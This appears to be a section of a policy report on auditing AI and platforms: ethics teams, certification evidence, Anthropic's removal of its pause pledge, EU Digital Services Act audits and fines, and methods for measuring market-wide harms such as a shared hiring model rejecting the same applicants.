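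*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, is based on interviews with 25 people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention for ethical problems when everyone else was working towards a product launch. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these employees relied on to persuade product teams. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

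Technical skill does not ensure that employees can get ethical concerns resolved. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, partly because they feared for their jobs and partly because the company had reasons to continue the work. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI might make other employees more cautious about raising concerns, though they cannot show how common retaliation is.

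Both studies predate the frontier reporting laws, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. Successful objections are also hard for outsiders to see, because if a reviewer persuades a team to spend two more weeks fixing a model, the public sees only a later release. Companies could publish how many releases their reviewers delayed, changed or stopped. If a hiring vendor's validators had approved all 200 of its releases unchanged, an auditor should ask whether the validators had ever been able to refuse one.

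### Certificates and inspections in other industries

Nobody yet has long-term evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes how companies develop AI. Older management standards provide indirect evidence, but companies that are already well run may be more likely to seek certification. If certified factories pollute 20% less than uncertified ones, but already polluted 15% less before certification, then certification did not cause most of the difference.

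In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006), Michael Toffel studied thousands of US factories to try to separate two explanations for why those that adopt ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, might be cleaner: the standard attracts cleaner factories, or it leads factories to improve. He found that the standard attracted factories that were already cleaner, but also that adopters improved more afterwards than similar factories that had not adopted it. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

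The evidence on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is similar. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a matched sample. Adopters were much more likely than non-adopters to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall. Matching cannot rule out every other explanation for these results. A company that expects to grow may get a certificate because large customers demand one, and those customers' orders could explain its growth even if its work stayed the same.

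Outside checks seem to affect how companies behave. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that at the time had no independent verification or penalties. Its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. Companies may have joined partly to improve their reputations, knowing that nobody would check their performance.

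Randomised inspections avoid the selection problem. California's workplace safety regulator picked some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign of job losses.

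This is the best evidence here that checks can change what organisations do, and it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which factories polluted less after their auditors became more honest. In both cases, inspectors could see the hazard or measure the smoke, and a government could punish what the checks found. A regulator that inspected randomly chosen employers for missing bias audits might get similar results.

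### Audits as ritual

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) gives the best-known argument that audits can spread without improving anything. Auditors cannot check all of an organisation's work, so they increasingly check its internal controls instead. The organisation then produces the policies, forms and minutes that auditors want to see. When an audit misses a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, and few ask whether auditing works.

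Power describes two ways an audit can go wrong. In the first, which he calls decoupling, the audit has little contact with the real work. A compliance officer at the hiring vendor might keep perfect files that no engineer reads. In the second, colonisation, the audit changes the work for the worse. Engineers might spend their time improving the numbers the auditor reports and neglect faults that are harder to measure.

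Parts of Local Law 144 fit this description. *Null Compliance* found that none of the published audits explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. One employer completed and posted an audit but attached a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

Even an audit done as a formality leaves records that someone may use later. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems only because employers had posted their audits, and without those records the agency's weak reviews would have been much harder to expose. A required signature also gives one person a reason to read the form before signing, and lets investigators know whom to question if the model does harm.

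Organisations can also come to follow procedures they first adopted for show. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new budgeting system largely for show. The agency hired people to maintain appearances, and as they gained influence, they pushed the agency to use the system properly. This is one case, but a compliance team hired to please a regulator could gain influence in the same way.

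Records help only if someone with authority reads them. They can also do harm if a regulator doesn't look further because the file is clean. A practical test is whether an audit ever leads the company to make a decision it would rather avoid, such as withdrawing a product. A vendor that has passed every audit for five years without changing anything may be very good, but its customers should ask for the auditor's detailed findings before assuming so.

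### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged from 2023 to pause development of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

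Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It believed that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

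The first argument is reasonable if a pause would leave the overall pace of AI development unchanged. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in accepting it, and its competitors can make the same argument. If three companies are almost level, none has a significant lead, so such a rule would not require any of them to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together.

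The policy did change some of Anthropic's conduct before 2026. In May 2025 the company applied stricter security and misuse safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Those safeguards cost money but did not prevent the model's release. Anthropic could have lost its market position by pausing, and it withdrew its commitment to pause.

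An auditor could not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because an audit could check whether the company kept the pledge only while it was part of the policy. California's SB-53 makes such policies enforceable, but a developer may change its own if it publishes the new version and its reasons. To make a pause binding, lawmakers would have to write the conditions for it into law and apply them to competitors as well.

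## Whether effects across many organisations can be audited

Lawmakers can bind every competitor to the same rule without knowing how those competitors collectively affect society. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest attempt so far to have auditors examine such effects. It covers online platforms rather than AI as such, but those platforms use AI to rank posts, recommend products and find illegal content.

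### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess the "systemic risks" of each service every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Providers must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to health or to children. They must also examine how their recommender systems, moderation and advertising affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

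Under Article 37, the platform pays an independent auditor to check once a year whether it has met these and its other duties. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, which is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes in the last two cases. The platform has a month to report what it will do about the recommendations, or why it won't follow them. It later publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply.

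Each audit still covers only one company. If a false rumour about a candidate spreads on five platforms, their auditors review five separate assessments, and none of them has to estimate the combined effect on the vote. A board of national regulators is responsible for comparing platforms, and it publishes a yearly report with the European Commission. The first report drew partly on the audits, according to an official notice quoted by a hostile blogger, fackel, in *The EU's 1st Report on 'Systemic Risks' under the Digital Services Act*. According to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, the second report, from July 2026, listed illegal goods on marketplaces among the most persistent risks across platforms. This risk persists partly because sellers return under new identities after a platform removes their products.

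### Criteria written by the audited company

The Act does not say how much risk to elections or to children is too much, so someone has to turn its duties into criteria, and mostly the platforms do this themselves. The EU's audit rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, refer to "benchmarks provided by the audited provider", on which the auditor may comment. The audit report published by X (2025) lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks as needed among the company's responsibilities. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders criticise them, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts them among the more useful disclosures.

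Nineteen services published audits in the first round in late 2024. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all of them and found that on Articles 34 and 35 the auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of the three named a feature that should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

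The auditors had little guidance. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which offers a decision-tree method for assessing effects on fundamental rights, notes that frameworks for assessing systemic risks under Articles 34 and 37 are still missing. Auditors have trouble with simpler duties too. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors seem to have understood the duty differently. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how the nineteen first-round audits verified the platforms' transparency practices.

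### How often auditors gave no opinion

In the first round, auditors declined to judge how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled systemic risks. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors that they should often withhold an opinion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert thinks the unstated reason is fear of liability if the Commission later disagrees.

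KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives figures for the second round of audits, which covered 23 services. KPMG audits some of these services itself, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
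| Consider how the service's design affects them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The last column corresponds to about four services for each duty. These services are a minority, but most are social media platforms under investigation, where an independent opinion would be most useful. Auditors gave positive opinions much more often, in 87% of cases, on Article 34(3), which requires platforms to keep the supporting documents.

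The third round of reports appeared around 1 December 2026, though some were still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors had again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's measures to protect minors, and Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. Comparing years has also become harder because several companies changed how they score risks, and Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one report with 45% fewer pages.

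One audit firm, FTI Consulting, has been willing to criticise, and in the first round it gave X the only negative opinions on systemic risk, even though X was under investigation. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. X also counted its policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their spread only as a safeguard, whereas FTI expected it to consider that the policy might also create risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

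However, changing auditors does not always help the company. AliExpress replaced KPMG, which had withheld its opinion in 2024, and by 2026 its auditor was FTI. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", while FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

### What the Commission did with the results

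By July 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act. The first, €120 million against X, was for breaching transparency duties. The other two concerned systemic risk, and in both the Commission relied on its own tests.

In May the European Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service. A testing organisation bought products from Temu anonymously for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The Commission also used data from customs and product safety authorities. Its list of the main evidence does not mention an audit,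 and KPMG notes that Temu had not published one by December 2025.

Two months later, the EU fined AliExpress €550 million for breaches that lasted at least until June 2025, so they overlapped with the period in which its auditor had declined to give an opinion. AliExpress had relied on one indicator that did not properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal goods from reappearing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. The Commission's tests found that the site recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had a sound system for managing risk.

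These cases are good evidence that a regulator can measure a platform's effect on the public, at least when the harm comes from a toy that someone can buy and test. They are much weaker evidence that the audits can do this, because the audits played no visible part in the findings. The Commission may have used audit reports to decide where to look, but it has not said so in these two cases.

Effects on elections are much harder to establish. *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) looks at recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. Romanian intelligence found an influence campaign with more than 25,000 TikTok accounts, but outsiders still knew too little about what happened on the platforms to judge whether the platforms' countermeasures were sufficient. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes rules adopted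 in July 2025 that let approved researchers request non-public data. A research team could use these rules to ask several platforms for the same data, which no company's auditor can do.

### Experiments on users as well as systems

A sociotechnical audit tests a system's outputs and also varies what the system shows people to measure how they respond. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Sociotechnical Audits* and tried it on online advertising.

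Researchers paid 244 volunteers to install browser software that recorded the advertisements they saw for a week. In the second week, the researchers paired the volunteers at random and swapped their advertisements, so each person saw those aimed at someone else. The volunteers found their own advertisements more interesting and responded to them more. But within a week they had begun to get used to the swapped ones, which suggests that part of the apparent success of targeting comes from repeated exposure. The two-week study was too short to show whether this would last.

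The researchers got their data from the users, so they did not need permission from any advertising company. They had no power to make anyone respond to the findings. Swapping the advertisements at random let them attribute the change in behaviour to targeting, but they could not attribute it to one company because the advertisements came from the whole web.

A regulator could use the same idea on recruiters. It could show some of them the hiring model's scores and others a different model's scores, then see how far their decisions follow the scores they were shown. If recruiters mostly ignore the scores, it matters less that many employers use the same model.

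### Mapping who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method based on Nancy Leveson's whole-system view of safety. Analysts start by identifying the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls whom, including the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back up. For each instruction, they ask what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it too early or late, or stopped it too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each failure.

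In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied STPA and the older failure modes analysis to software that generates images from text. They examined how data is prepared, how the image model is combined with other models, and how it is used. They found social and ethical hazards in how models, users and development teams interact, even though they knew very little about the model itself.

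The method can cover more than one company. A diagram for the hiring model could include the vendor, ten employers, their recruiters, a regulator and the applicants. Analysts could use it to see, before any applicant is rejected, that the vendor can change all ten employers' decisions with one update, and that nobody receives any information about people whom every employer rejects.

The information for such a diagram is spread across all the organisations, so analysts need interviews and documents from each. STPA identifies a missing control and who could add it, which is more useful for repairs than for assigning blame. It does not estimate how many people are affected. If no organisation is responsible for the missing control, as when applicants are rejected everywhere, a legislature or regulator would have to create it.

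### Watching a whole market

Incident databases are the simplest form of market-wide monitoring. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, so readers can see whether similar failures occur at different companies, but companies don't have to respond to entries about them. A report may point to the cause of a failure, but counting reports doesn't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

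Supplier registers can show that many organisations depend on the same supplier before anything goes wrong. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record their contracts with technology suppliers and give the register to their supervisors. In November 2025 the European supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and they can now oversee all 19 directly. This is the clearest case of market-wide monitoring leading to new powers over named companies, though it addresses the risk of a supplier failing rather than unfair decisions.

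A register is less useful to the public if only officials can act on it. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study which concluded that Canada's federal AI register let people see the government's systems but gave them no way to challenge those systems.

Regulators can also survey companies. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 financial firms about their use of AI. Three quarters already used it, and three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. A survey can reveal this kind of concentration, but it can't establish who is responsible for a harm. Surveys are cheap and can cover firms of every size, but they rely on respondents to answer honestly and to know what they are using. Almost half of the firms in this survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

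### Finding the people whom ten employers reject

Suppose again that ten employers use one hiring model, which wrongly rejects the same fifth of qualified applicants at all of them. If every employer recorded the vendor and version, a supplier register would show that they shared a model, but not whether it had wrongly rejected anyone.

To audit effects across employers, a regulator would need to link their decisions about the same person. Suppose it obtains records for 1,000 people who applied to all ten employers, with codes in place of names, and 500 of them are qualified. The model the employers share rejects all 500 unqualified people and 100 of the qualified ones, so all ten employers reject the same 600 people.

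The effect of sharing a model is the difference between the 600 people whom all ten employers reject and the roughly 500 whom they would all reject if they used different models. Ten different models would all reject the same 500 unqualified people if they were good at spotting them, and would differ only in which qualified people they wrongly rejected. The regulator would greatly exaggerate the effect by comparing the 600 with chance. Each employer rejects 60% of applicants, so if the ten decisions were unrelated, only about six people in 1,000 would be rejected everywhere (0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006).

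The regulator therefore also needs evidence about who was qualified. It could have assessors review a random 100 of the 600 rejected people without seeing their scores. With the shared model, the assessors would find about 17 qualified people. With ten models that made independent errors, they would probably find none. The assessors could have the same biases as the model, so the regulator should choose people who had no part in labelling the model's training data.

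Combining linked market records with this blind review is the only one of these methods that would detect the problem directly. The vendor may already hold the linked data, as pymetrics did, but its contracts or data protection law may prevent it from combining different customers' records. If the employers used ten vendors, a public authority would have to collect the data.

The regulator could attribute the wrongful rejections to the vendor's model, and require the vendor to correct it or offer rejected people a second assessment by another method. It would be harder to blame any one employer for all of them using the same model, since each may have chosen the most accurate one on sale without knowing what the others had bought.

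### Public authorities or wider company audits

Mökander argues that AI audits should also cover how systems affect users, societies and the natural environment over time. This could be practical because auditors already have access to companies, and a large vendor may hold most of the data on its own wider effects. For example, a law could require a vendor of hiring software to count the people its model rejects at every employer, and have an auditor check the count.

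The DSA shows that such a law would also need to give auditors specific tests, approved by someone with public authority. Where the DSA gave auditors an open-ended duty and let the company propose the benchmark, they mostly checked paperwork, and they often stepped back when the Commission became involved. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, applied their own tests to the second round of risk assessments. One test was whether a platform treats its own design as a source of risk or blames only users who misuse it. Auditors could apply a test like this.

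Public authorities can also buy products anonymously, compel several companies to hand over data, and punish violations they find. But they are slow. The Commission took almost 19 months to reach a decision in the case it opened against Temu in October 2024, even though anyone could buy the evidence. Albert adds that the American government's hostility to fines on US platforms makes the Commission cautious. A regulator with few specialists might also collect a large register and never analyse it.

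The DSA already contains a workable division of labour. AliExpress made separate commitments on matters such as the traceability of its traders. It must report regularly to an independent monitoring trustee, who reports to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Breaching these commitments counts as breaching the Act.

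For hiring software, a public authority could choose how to measure effects across employers and could link their records, while auditors check that each vendor's and employer's records are complete and accurate. Auditors are good at such checks, which do not require them to decide how much harm to society is acceptable. The authority would still have to act on the result, since no single employer has a reason to look for people whom every employer rejects.
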